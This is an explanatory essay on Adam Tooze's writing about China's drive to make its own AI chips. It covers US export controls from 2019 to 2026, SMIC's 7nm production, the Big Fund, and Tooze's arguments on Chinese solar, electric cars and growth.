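# Adam Tooze on China's semiconductor self-reliance and AI industrial policy

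## Background: Adam Tooze and China's effort to make its own AI chips

Adam Tooze is an economic historian at Columbia University and a widely read commentator on the world economy. He argues that the United States turned semiconductors into a weapon against China, and that Western observers underrate what Chinese state-led development can achieve. Both arguments bear on Beijing's policy of self-reliance, which means making critical technology at home so that no foreign government can cut it off. That policy is hard to carry out for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, because China has depended on foreign suppliers at almost every stage of making them.

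### Tooze's career and his turn to China

Tooze holds a chair of history at Columbia and directs its European Institute. He earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 1996 and taught at Cambridge and Yale before moving to New York. The Committee on Global Thought's *Adam Tooze* lists five books: *Statistics and the German State* (2001), *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) on the Nazi economy, *The Deluge* (2014) on the First World War and its aftermath, *Crashed* (2018) on the financial crisis, and *Shutdown* (2021) on Covid. He writes for the Financial Times and the London Review of Books and co-hosts Foreign Policy's podcast Ones and Tooze. His newsletter, Chartbook, includes both his own numbered essays and "Top Links" round-ups, which mostly excerpt other writers, so a passage on chips there may well be someone else's reporting. Chartbook had more than 160,000 subscribers,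 according to a Guardian profile by Robert P. Baird, reposted on e-mc2.gr as *The crisis whisperer*.

Tooze became seriously interested in China fairly late. In *Dual-circulation*, Tooze (2025) traced this to 2006 and 2007, when he was starting *The Deluge* and decided that nobody could write about modernity without thinking "outward from China". He lectured in Shanghai in 2024, travelled through the country in July 2025, and returned to Beijing in spring 2026 for the China Development Forum. In *Transcript*, Kuo (2026) interviewed him during that visit. By then he was most of the way through HSK3, the third level of the standard Mandarin curriculum, and had just sent off the manuscript of a book on the energy transition. In the summer of 2025, he described his claims about China as "absolutely at the humility level".

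Tooze's work on China deals mainly with energy and much less with chips. His new book, *Carbon*, is due in February 2027, and Penguin Random House's *Carbon* presents it as a history of how the West lost control of climate politics. In *Engagement, honesty and respect*, Peng (2026) asked him for the state magazine Beijing Review what Western analysts miss about the Chinese economy. He called himself "a huge champion of new energy" as a source of growth, then added, "Another may be microelectronics." Caixin's *亚当·图兹*, the index of his columns for the Chinese business magazine, lists no headline about semiconductors between late January and July 2026.

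### Making an AI chip

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, or Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, design an accelerator by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA). China has the engineers but has lacked the software. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes HiSilicon's latest phone chip as at least equal to the best Western designs of its generation. Yet only American companies sold mature software for designing such a chip, and the US government had barred them from renewing Huawei's licences since 2020. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used a pirated copy.

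The designer hands the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the world leader, and SMIC in Shanghai is the most advanced in China. The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and adds or polishes material. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small the features can be. The finest method uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes complete EUV machines. ASML was ready to ship them to China, but in early 2020 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to withhold permission. Chinese foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, most of which also come from ASML.

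Lithography, which gets most of the attention, is one of several gaps in China's chipmaking equipment. Economics Observatory, a British research site, reported in 2025 that Chinese toolmakers had reached high self-sufficiency in etching, cleaning, polishing and stripping off the light-sensitive coating. Foundries still needed foreign technology to apply and develop that coating, to implant ions in the silicon and to measure the results. The shortfall was much larger for advanced production, at least in 2023, when experts told CSIS that all of China's equipment companies together could supply less than a tenth of the types of machine that a 7nm plant requires.

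An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted in the same package as the processor. HBM supplies a model's parameters to the processor fast enough to keep its circuits from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have made nearly all of it. A shortage of HBM can therefore limit how many Chinese accelerators are finished, even when the foundry has made more than enough processors.

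Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's programming platform, and have built up many years of code on it. Huawei has its own equivalent, CANN, but moving a program from one to the other takes engineers time. The US government has much less power to keep China from writing a rival platform than to block shipments of machines. The difficulty is mostly developers' habits and the work they have already put into CUDA.

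### Ascend, SMIC and 7nm without EUV

Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company from Shenzhen, sells AI accelerators designed by HiSilicon under the name Ascend. TSMC made the first Ascend 910, released in 2019. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and SMIC took over later versions, although some contained TSMC-made processors obtained through an intermediary. The 910C joins two processors in one package. In *Semiconductors*, a study of Chinese-language sources for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) counted Huawei among China's greatest assets in chips because it organises a large network of suppliers and can help fit future Chinese AI models to its own hardware.

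SMIC makes these processors at 7nm, which is the name of a generation of technology, or process node, and no longer measures any particular part of the chip. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, and in a single exposure the best DUV machines can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. The densest layers of a 7nm chip need lines about twice as close together, so SMIC divides the pattern for such a layer into two or more coarser ones and prints them in turn, each slightly offset from the last. In a related technique, it prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow lines where there had been one.

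TSMC reached mass production at 7nm by 2018 with this method, without EUV. But every extra pass takes machine time, so the same equipment produces fewer wafers. Each pass can also misalign the pattern or add a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Industry sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent in 2023, CSIS reported, while TSMC had achieved 76 percent in its early 7nm production in 2017.

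A foundry pays for the whole wafer whether or not the chips on it work. CSIS assumed a price of $10,000 for a wafer holding 550 phone processors. That comes to about $18 per working chip if all of them work and $36 if half do. Defects ruin a larger share of AI processors because those chips are far larger. If defects occur at random and a single defect ruins a chip, doubling the chip's area squares the yield, so a 50 percent yield falls to 25 percent. Designers recover some of the lost yield by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

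A government can afford the cost. CSIS calculated that, at the same assumed price, $4.2 billion a year would buy the entire output of a 7nm plant producing 35,000 wafers a month. That is about three times the capacity one industry source thought SMIC then had at 7nm. Lost volume is harder to make up, because a subsidy does not increase the number of working chips per wafer, and expansion requires obtaining more machines.

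Most people outside the industry learned of SMIC's progress after Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. HiSilicon had designed the phone's 7nm processor and SMIC had made it. American controls had aimed to prevent this, and Chinese state media declared the sanctions a failure. CSIS called the chip a legitimate breakthrough but said it left China short of the world's best. It also noted that SMIC had been selling simpler 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining since July 2022 at the latest, had been developing the phone chip's process since at least early 2020, and was plainly using American equipment. The phone is good evidence that the controls of 2019 and 2020 had gaps, but much weaker evidence about the stricter rules of October 2022, which came after SMIC had bought most of the machines it needed.

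### Made in China 2025 and the Big Fund

Chinese governments have tried to build a chip industry since the 1950s, at first with Soviet help, but as late as 2000 domestic producers met a tiny fraction of demand. The current effort dates from the mid-2010s. In 2015 the State Council launched Made in China 2025, an industrial policy that covered ten priority sectors and set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025. Economics Observatory cited a forecast that China would reach 50 percent that year. According to Duchâtel and colleagues, semiconductors are the only one of the ten sectors in which the government missed its targets. People who think American restrictions work cite this as proof, while those who disagree say China is merely late.

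The main national instrument for financing the industry is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which everyone calls the Big Fund. It invests in chip companies, largely by taking shares in them, where an ordinary subsidy programme would hand out grants. Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, gave the size of its three phases:

| Phase | Year | Capital in yuan | In dollars at the time |
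|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2014 | 138.7 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Two | 2019 | 204.1 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Three | 2024 | 344 billion | $47.5 billion |

On these figures, the third phase is slightly larger than the first two combined, at 344 billion yuan against 342.8 billion, though Lim described it as almost as large. It is close to the $53 billion that the American CHIPS Act offered chipmakers, but the Big Fund is only part of what the Chinese state spends on chips. CSIS put total government support for chip self-sufficiency at more than $100 billion before the third phase existed.

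The finance ministry is the biggest shareholder in phase three, with 17 percent, according to Daily Sabah's *China sets up third fund with $47.5B to boost chip industry*, and five large state banks hold about 6 percent each. Earlier phases funded SMIC, China's second-largest foundry Hua Hong, and the memory maker YMTC. China depends on foreign suppliers most for chipmaking equipment. Phase three, which began operating on the last day of 2024, is meant mainly for companies that make this equipment, Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending* reported.

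In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors indicted the chief executive for bribery in March 2024. The heaviest known sentence went to Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, who was outside the fund. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, which becomes life imprisonment if he commits no further crime. Caixin's *China sentences former chip magnate to death with reprieve for corruption* (2025) placed his case within a crackdown centred on the fund. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) described his conduct as a scheme to let an associate's company buy property cheaply.

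Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry meant to rival TSMC, closed in June 2021 after three years of investment without selling a chip. Its backer was the Wuhan city government, so its collapse is better evidence of waste by local officials competing for prestige projects than of how the Big Fund picks companies.

Beijing has also guaranteed customers for its chipmakers. Shanghai tried out a rule requiring half of certain purchases to be domestic, and the central government then extended it nationwide. Duchâtel and colleagues noted that in November 2025 China began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and told those less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign ones.

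### American controls, 2019 to 2026

The US government has relied mainly on two legal tools. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American control to goods made abroad with American technology, and since every advanced foundry uses American machines, it can cover almost any advanced chip. The first controls applied to individual companies, but from October 2022 they covered China as a whole.

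- May 2019: The Commerce Department puts Huawei on the Entity List. Many chips made outside the United States escape the rule, and Huawei goes on ordering its own designs from TSMC.
- May and August 2020: Commerce applies the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips that HiSilicon designs, then to all chips made with American technology and sold to Huawei. The company's revenue falls 28.5 percent in 2021.
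- December 2020: SMIC joins the Entity List. Commerce presumes refusal only for items "uniquely required" for chips of 10nm and below, and few machines fit that description, because the same equipment also makes older chips.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips to all of China, along with equipment for making logic chips of 16nm or below. It also bars Americans from helping Chinese plants produce them. Japan and the Netherlands bring in equipment controls of their own in July and September 2023.
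- October 2023: Washington tightens the limits on AI chips to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fit just under the first set.
- December 2024: New rules cover high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and Commerce adds about 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- May 2025: The Trump administration withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. It warns that using Huawei's chips anywhere may breach American law, and restricts sales of EDA software to China.
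- July and August 2025: It lifts the software ban in return for faster Chinese shipments of rare earths. It lets Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker AI chip that it had blocked in April, and AMD the MI308, in exchange for 15 percent of the companies' China revenue. At the end of August it tightens equipment sales to foreign-owned chip plants in China.
- November 2025: After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Busan, Washington suspends for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more. Beijing postpones new controls on rare earths.
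- December 2025 and January 2026: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the American government. Commerce then replaces its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

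## Tooze on American efforts to hold back Chinese technology

American controls on Huawei began in May 2019, but Tooze dates the change of strategy behind them to December 2017, when the first Trump administration published its National Security Strategy. He wrote about the document on his website. In *46 in medias res*, a look back at his writing on the Biden years from shortly before the 2024 election, he recalled his "shock at realizing the fundamental shift in US strategic posture against China". In the main texts he lists there, chips are usually one example among several, and the export controls seldom get more than a sentence or two.

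### From Trump's strategy to Biden's

In July 2020, Tooze wrote in a London Review of Books piece on *Schism* that the trade war had become "a dramatic grand strategic stand-off", which included the "all-out campaign against Huawei". He expected little relief from a change of president. Chartbook 23, from June 2021, gives a chronology of Biden's early China policy, starting in May 2019, when Biden told a crowd in Iowa that the Chinese were no competition. A year later he was campaigning for a united front of allies against China. An adviser told the Economist that Biden had needed to be "reprogrammed". Tooze credited this shift to the foreign-policy professionals around the candidate, many of them from the consultancy WestExec, and to Democrats in Congress, above all Chuck Schumer.

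Several entries concern technology. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission blacklisted Huawei and four other Chinese companies, and in April the Commerce Department added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. In June the Senate voted 68 to 32 for a bill with a headline figure of $250 billion, including money for American chip plants. Tooze agreed with critics at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that America was getting both a confrontation with China and an inadequate industrial policy. The Biden administration did not open trade talks with Beijing until late May, four months after the inauguration.

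Tooze warned readers that he had compiled the list out of anxiety and that it covered only the American side. In one entry, Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, blames the end of engagement largely on Xi Jinping's own policies. Readers cannot judge whether he was right from a list of American moves alone.

*Washington's disruptive new consensus*, which Tooze published in December 2022, two months after the October controls, is about the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's package of green subsidies, and Europe's anger about it. It mentions the "tech war" only in passing, but one passage leads directly to his later argument about chips. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the US Trade Representative replied that no trade panel could review what Washington does for its national security. Tooze felt "a cold wind blowing". He also remarked that Europe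 could be complacent as long as the new policy was aimed mainly at China.

### Yellen's terms for peace

Tooze's fullest statement on holding back Chinese technology is his April 2023 Foreign Policy column, *America Has Dictated Its Economic Peace Terms to China*. Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, had just given a speech meant to calm relations. She denied that war was becoming inevitable and argued that people feared it because they thought America was declining and would fight to stop China overtaking it. She said the American economy was thriving, so Washington had no reason to stifle China's modernisation. She also said it would restrict trade only for national security and with narrow measures.

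Tooze first noted that this reassurance depends on America being ahead and does not cover the case in which it falls behind. He then argued that Yellen's promise, with its exception for security, works only in a "Goldilocks world", where the technologies that matter to the military are marginal to the wider economy. He did not believe in such a world, and cited the attempt to hobble Huawei, the listing of Chinese universities and "sanctions against the entire chip supply chain". The last phrase overstates the rules of October 2022, which did not restrict most older chips. It is closer to the truth for AI, because the rules restrict the chips that AI developers most want.

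Tooze concluded that Washington had claimed the right to decide which Chinese growth was acceptable, a claim no Chinese government could recognize as legitimate. He wrote that China "is not Japan or Germany after 1945" and would aim for at least parity. He argued that the United States was "simply asking for a fight" unless it was willing to negotiate peaceful change.

Two weeks later, in the Financial Times article *Washington isn’t listening to business on China any more*, Tooze asked why nobody in Washington was holding the policy back. He borrowed the social theorist Karl Polanyi's term "peace interest", which refers to groups whose position across borders gives them a reason to oppose war. American companies with money in China had played that role since the 1990s. Tooze's main example was Hank Paulson, who ran Goldman Sachs and then managed relations with Beijing as George W. Bush's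 treasury secretary. Under Biden, Tooze wrote, big business had less influence on the central questions of strategy than at any time since the Cold War. He wanted talks on Taiwan first and, in the longer run, a new security order in East Asia that accommodated China's rise. He did not hope for big business to return to power.

The claim about business was accurate in 2023 but held for only about two years. In 2025 and early 2026 the second Trump administration eased the rules on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, also cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Business had regained influence over China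 policy, but this influence came from one very valuable company with access to the president.

Tooze did not think either government wanted an all-out economic war. In a July 2023 essay on Yellen's visit to Beijing, which Spectre's *“Bidenomics” in the International Context* quotes, he compared the relationship to a sparring match in which "neither side is looking for the knock out punch" but both hit hard enough to force a reaction. He said powerful forces were behind the contest on both sides. This account is more even-handed than the chronology of 2021.

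### "Aggressive defense" and the trouble with Intel

Tooze's newsletter Chartbook covered chips in an October 2023 round-up, *Chip wars, deglobalization, a maverick economist & Russia reorienting*. Its introduction to one item describes semiconductors as a field of geopolitical contest "with America playing aggressive defense". In its own voice, and without disputing the military rationale, the newsletter says that AI systems built on such chips are crucial to surveillance, supercomputers and hypersonic missiles, and that America therefore wants to stop China both from buying the technology and from developing its own. The details of the coming rules, and the remark that the chips could give China "a military edge", come from Bloomberg.

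In March 2024 Tooze returned to the subject in a Financial Times column titled "America's economic security doctrine has taken on a darker hue". Later that year he listed the column under "economic state(war)craft".

He was also sceptical of the other half of American policy, the subsidies for chip plants at home. *Nodes, rebar and private equity*, which Tooze wrote in August 2024, followed Intel's announcement that it would cut 15,000 jobs and suspend its dividend. Governments had by then promised the company more than $20 billion, mainly in the United States and Germany. He had argued against the German subsidy on television in 2023, and he now gave his reasons in full:

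- **Scale:** The largest chipmakers can each invest over $10 billion a quarter. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion for plants is therefore about what one of them spends in a year, and the government takes many months to pay it out.
- **Timing:** Chips go through violent cycles of shortage and glut. Politicians in 2023 were reacting to the shortage that followed Covid while the industry was already sliding into a glut.
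- **Structure:** Public money can shape an industry when it is young or has many competitors. A few companies dominate chips, and "the winning and losing hands were already distributed".
- **Intel itself:** The company had missed mobile phones, made serious mistakes in manufacturing and then missed AI. It expected to sell $500 million of AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia was selling about $20 billion every quarter.

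A reader objected in a comment on the post that the act had also awarded billions to TSMC, Samsung and Micron, which were in much better shape. This is a fair objection to the verdict on the act as a whole, but it doesn't refute the verdict on Intel.

Tooze did not apply this reasoning to China in the post, and it fits poorly with his respect for Chinese industrial policy. The third phase of the Big Fund is roughly as large as the CHIPS Act and faces the same oligopoly. One difference is that Chinese companies, unlike Intel, have been partly protected from their strongest competitors in a large home market, because Washington's controls kept the best products of Nvidia and TSMC out of China.

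### The security case and Tooze's answer

Supporters of the controls argue that the same advanced chips can train a chatbot or a military system, and that the seller cannot verify which. In a review of industrial policy for semiconductors, Bown and Wang (2024) named weapons, surveillance and AI among the future uses of chips that cause concern. They also noted the danger that countries will weaponize trade dependence.

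Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made both arguments. In September 2022 he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips. In April 2023, in a speech that Farrell and Newman quote in *The New Economic Security State*, he warned that free-market policy had left the country reliant on others for semiconductors and critical minerals. He said such dependencies "could be exploited for economic or geopolitical leverage", an argument Beijing could also use to justify making its own AI chips.

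Defenders of Biden's record also deny that he sought conflict with China. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), described his central aim as a framework for strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence".

By late 2026 the debate centred on a newer argument about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group attributed it to the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks. The argument is that if models can soon build their successors without human help, whoever gets there first may gain a decisive lead, so America should use its advantage in compute now. Its second step is that if the technology is dangerous enough that American laboratories should slow down, they can do so only if China slows as well. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has led the opposing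 camp. He regards self-improvement as an ordinary stage of AI development and thinks tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance instead of keeping it dependent on American chips.

On 15 November 2026 the administration tightened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on the use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, where Chinese developers had been renting chips they could not import. Rhodium Group noted that the rule also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and limits Chinese designers' access to foreign foundries. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) saw the move as overdue, arguing that Washington could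 not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit.

Tooze's main answer to the security case is still his column on Yellen. In it, he granted that security is the basic function of states and did not deny that chips have military uses. He objected that a government that defines its security broadly enough will end up controlling another country's development, even if it says its measures are narrowly targeted. The November 2026 rule supports him on this point, since controls that once covered only hardware shipments now also cover rented computing time. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, similarly argued in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on compute cannot work without covering more and more of the digital economy.

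A supporter of the controls can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody can separate military AI from commercial AI, denying chips to the Chinese army means denying them to Chinese companies too, and the damage to China's growth has to be accepted. Tooze proposes a negotiated settlement instead, but he did not say in these columns what it would allow China to buy, or what the United States should do about AI chips during the talks. His 2023 argument about the legitimacy of American leadership also does not answer the claim that a lead of months could be decisive.

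Tooze's posts after the November rule open with the scandal surrounding it. Huang had resigned on 12 November over his links to a Megaspeed executive, then returned eleven days later. In *Recursively accelerating accumulation* (2026), Tooze began with the resignation, the fall in the markets and Nvidia's record revenue. The next day, in *Top Links 1297 Nvidia shambles. China bonds. Global poverty* (2026), he marvelled that Trump and Vance had persuaded Nvidia's board that Huang was not a security risk: "It was that way around!" The remark is Tooze's own, written to introduce another writer's report. It comments on who holds power in Washington, much like the column on the peace interest, and takes no position on the controls.

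### Whether the controls caused the drive for self-reliance

China's push for self-reliance began before the American controls, so the controls cannot be its original cause, although their critics often suggest that America brought it on itself. Beijing founded the Big Fund in 2014 and adopted Made in China 2025 a year later. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List only in 2019, and even the strategy document that shocked Tooze in Miami came more than two years after Made in China 2025.

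The motives go back further. Phenomenal World (2026) connected the policy partly to China's fear of relying on imported commodities. The country has been a net importer of oil since the early 1990s and of food since 2004, and Xi was warning about foreign dependence soon after he came to power. Tooze himself, interviewed by Kuo in Dalian in June 2026 (*China Shock 2.0*), traced Made in China 2025 to Industry 4.0, a German programme for digital manufacturing launched at the Hanover trade fair in about 2011. Chinese engineers in the audience liked the idea, he said, and "kind of went ahead and actually did it". On his account, the ambition came from industrial competition, not from American sanctions.

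The Chinese state had a plan for self-reliance, but the country's most capable companies had good commercial reasons to ignore it. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of China's technology policy, has argued that Chinese companies preferred foreign chips until Washington cut them off. Huawei's conduct fits his argument, since the company kept ordering from TSMC until the rules of 2020 left it no choice. A company that must sell phones or train models buys the best component available, and before the controls that was rarely a Chinese one.

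After the controls, Chinese suppliers that had been a patriotic second choice became, for some products, the only ones whose supply could not be cut off overnight. The controls therefore gave private companies their own reason to want the self-reliance Beijing had sought for years, as well as speeding up existing policy. State funding also grew. About four-fifths of the capital in the Big Fund's three phases dates from 2019 or later, although Beijing might have enlarged the fund without the controls.

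Later studies mostly address the speed of the effort. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) covered a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, September 2026), written for CSIS, concluded that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. The two findings are compatible, because a ban can keep the best chips from Chinese developers for years while sending their orders, and the experience gained from filling them, to local suppliers.

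It is easier to judge whether China would abandon the effort if Washington relented, because Washington partly did. In late 2025, with the H20 back on sale, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Mueller, who opposes the controls, also pointed out that the Communist Party was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products. Beijing would hardly need such pressure if its companies no longer wanted foreign chips, so Triolo's point about their preferences probably still holds for some of them. The pressure also weakens Huang's argument, since a government that turns away American chips when it can get them does not intend to stay dependent on them.

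## Why Tooze thinks the West underrates China's capacity

Whether China can replace American chips depends on what its companies and government can do, and Tooze thinks Western observers habitually underestimate both. His argument is spread across Chartbook essays published since 2024 on coal, solar panels, cars and theories of economic growth.

### A country too big to be a case study

Tooze starts with China's size. In *Whither China?* (2025), he used coal production to divide economic history into three periods: a long one before industry, a Western one that ended in the late twentieth century, and a Chinese one that began around 2000. China's income per head was below Sudan's and Zambia's in the 1970s, but by 2025 it was close to the World Bank's threshold for high-income countries.

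Tooze concludes that social scientists are wrong to treat China either as one more developing country or as an exception to a rule. "It is the ball game", he told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo in July 2025. He said that all the other middle-income countries economists study add up to about six Chinese provinces. He thinks Western writers avoid this conclusion because it is "disempowering", since it means the West no longer drives world history.

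The figures come from a calculation by the economist Branko Milanović, which Tooze quoted in a later essay, *Modern growth surges*. Milanović multiplied the number of people who lived through a boom by the factor by which their average income grew. China had an average of 1.23 billion people between 1978 and 2022, and their income grew 8.1 percent a year, or about 31-fold, for a total of 38 billion. For Japan from 1952 to 1991, with 105 million people and growth of 7.1 percent a year, Milanović gave 1.9 billion, a twentieth of China's total. The correct product is about 1.5 billion, so China's lead is nearer 25-fold. Most of that lead comes from population, since China had almost twelve times as many people as Japan but multiplied their incomes only about twice as much.

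Tooze then made his own comparison, using the historical GDP estimates begun by Angus Maddison:

| Boom | GDP added, at 2011 prices | Share of world growth in the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1865–1914 | $0.74 trillion | about 30 percent |
| Japan, 1953–1991 | $3.5 trillion | just over 10 percent |
| China, 1978–2022 | $25.3 trillion | about 25 percent |

Tooze acknowledged that the United States of the railway age accounted for a slightly larger share of world growth than China. He still holds that nothing in recorded economic history matches China for scale and speed, and the middle column supports him on scale. If China has no real precedent, then other countries' stalling at middle income is little guide to whether China will stall, but the lack of precedent doesn't show that China will keep succeeding either.

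### Solar power

Tooze's best evidence that Chinese policy can remake a world industry is solar power. In *Beyond the "Marshall Plan"* (2025), he reported that China installed more than 250 gigawatts of panels in the first half of 2025 according to the think tank Ember, or 212 according to the official count. That was more than the United States had ever installed. India came second in the same period with 24 gigawatts. The United States added only 50 gigawatts in all of 2024, its record year. Tooze called this a tenth of the Chinese rate, or a fifth after adjusting for the smaller US electricity system.

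Those two ratios overstate China's lead. Tooze doubled the figure for a half-year in which, by his own account, companies were rushing to build before a change in subsidies, and he expected only 300 to 310 gigawatts for all of 2025. His essay puts China's 2024 total at 277 gigawatts. The United States built nearly a fifth as much that year, or a little over a third after the same adjustment. Capacity also overstates output, because panels produce nothing for most of the day. Jeremy Wallace, interviewed in China Focus' *It's Not Always Sunny in Beijing w/ Jeremy Wallace*, divided capacity by five or six and got the equivalent of about sixty nuclear plants for 2025. Solar supplied around 10 percent of China's electricity that year.

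Tooze cited a rough estimate that Chinese factories could make 1,200 gigawatts of solar panels a year, when he expected the whole world to install 650 to 700 in 2025. Western governments call this overcapacity. He replied that stabilising the climate requires 700 to 1,000 gigawatts a year, so the factories are about the right size for that goal. In spring 2026 he told Kuo (2026), in *Adam Tooze is Chinamaxxing!*, that he was "still a critic of the idea of oversupply".

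He also thinks China got all this cheaply. He quoted a figure of $50 billion in government subsidies to solar manufacturers between 2011 and 2023, about as much as the American CHIPS Act, and said that if it was roughly right, the subsidies were "a spectacularly effective use of public funds". He had the figure second-hand and described it as "attributed to" the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

Better evidence comes from a 2026 study by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, which they summarise in VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?*. Chinese cities and provinces introduced solar subsidies at different times and with different generosity, and the researchers found that these local policies explain about half of the fall in world solar prices, which have dropped by more than 90 percent since 2004.

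The study also indicates that much of the credit for solar belongs to provincial governments rather than Beijing. Wallace said the central government had not always wanted to be in charge of solar. Tooze similarly describes "helter-skelter private sector innovation" and successive waves of national and local subsidy, with Beijing setting only the general direction. Solar is therefore good evidence of what competing provinces and private companies can do with public money, but weaker evidence of what a central investment vehicle like the Big Fund can do.

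### Electric cars

Chinese companies have also beaten foreign ones for customers, which subsidising factories does not guarantee. *Can Western carmakers derisk in China?* (Tooze, 2024) addresses the complaint that German carmakers kept investing in China while Berlin urged them to diversify. German companies invested €7.3 billion there in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023. Tooze thought the carmakers understood their position better than the politicians did. China is the largest car market and is where the industry's future is being decided. A company that leaves may be safer if war breaks out over Taiwan, but it loses touch with its strongest competitors.

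By then the foreign companies were already losing to Chinese carmakers, which outsold the foreign joint ventures in China for the first time in the summer of 2023. General Motors had sold 4.1 million cars there in 2017, and Tooze put its 2024 sales at 1.8 million, which must have been an estimate because the year was not over. He called it "a competitive defeat, plain and simple".

He gave several reasons. Some buyers were reacting to American hostility. Sales of electric and hybrid cars had surged since 2021, while the joint ventures still made mostly petrol models. The state also helped with subsidies. BYD, the leading electric carmaker, received 2.18 billion yuan in 2023, 28 percent more than the year before.

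The shift has continued. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *China's auto industry* put domestic brands' share of the passenger market at 58 percent, up from 33 percent in 2019. These brands had close to 90 percent of electric sales but less than a third of the rest, so foreign companies still led in the older technology. Chinese carmakers won by getting to a new product first, and Tesla was the only foreign brand in a position to compete with them on it.

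Market share is also a poor measure of efficiency. Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?* found that Tesla earns six to seven times as much revenue per employee as BYD, and that Volkswagen is well ahead of China's largest carmakers. Rhodium acknowledged that lower Chinese prices affect the comparison. The finding does little to weaken Tooze's claim that Chinese companies now lead in technology, but it counts against treating their low prices as proof of superior productivity.

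### The Nobel laureates and the bet on free societies

Tooze has argued since at least 2021, when he wrote *Why there is no solution to our age of crisis without China* for the New Statesman, that China's rise disproves the assumption that economic progress naturally leads to liberalism. He developed this into an attack on a specific theory in October 2024, after Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics.

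The three laureates argue that institutions explain why some countries are rich, but wealth may also produce good institutions. To separate cause from effect, they looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and could not result from modern incomes. They chose the death rates of European settlers in the colonies. Settlers set up institutions that protected their own rights in places where they could survive, while colonial powers built institutions for extracting wealth where settlers died in large numbers, and this difference lasted.

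In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson applied the theory to China. They argue that a country with "extractive" institutions can grow rapidly from a low base for a time by moving resources into industry. Lasting growth needs innovation, though, which threatens the people in power because new companies destroy old ones. They therefore expect China's growth to fade unless its institutions change.

Tooze (2024), in *An economics Nobel for Biden's neocon moment*, answered that China's growth is the greatest economic success of all time and does not fit the laureates' "liberal script". He described the Communist Party as "a non-liberal but inclusive regime". He also connected the laureates' theory to the Biden administration's policy, which he saw as a wager that "free societies" would produce better patents and researchers than China. He called their view of history "Whiggery", the habit of reading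 the past as progress towards liberal freedom.

Much of the essay is about the theory's political associations, including the Biden administration's enthusiasm for it and a column in which Acemoglu and Robinson defended Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. These associations don't make the theory false. China's past growth doesn't refute it either, because the theory allows for a long burst of growth under authoritarian rule. Tooze's essays on solar and cars give stronger evidence against it, because Chinese companies in those industries are no longer behind anyone.

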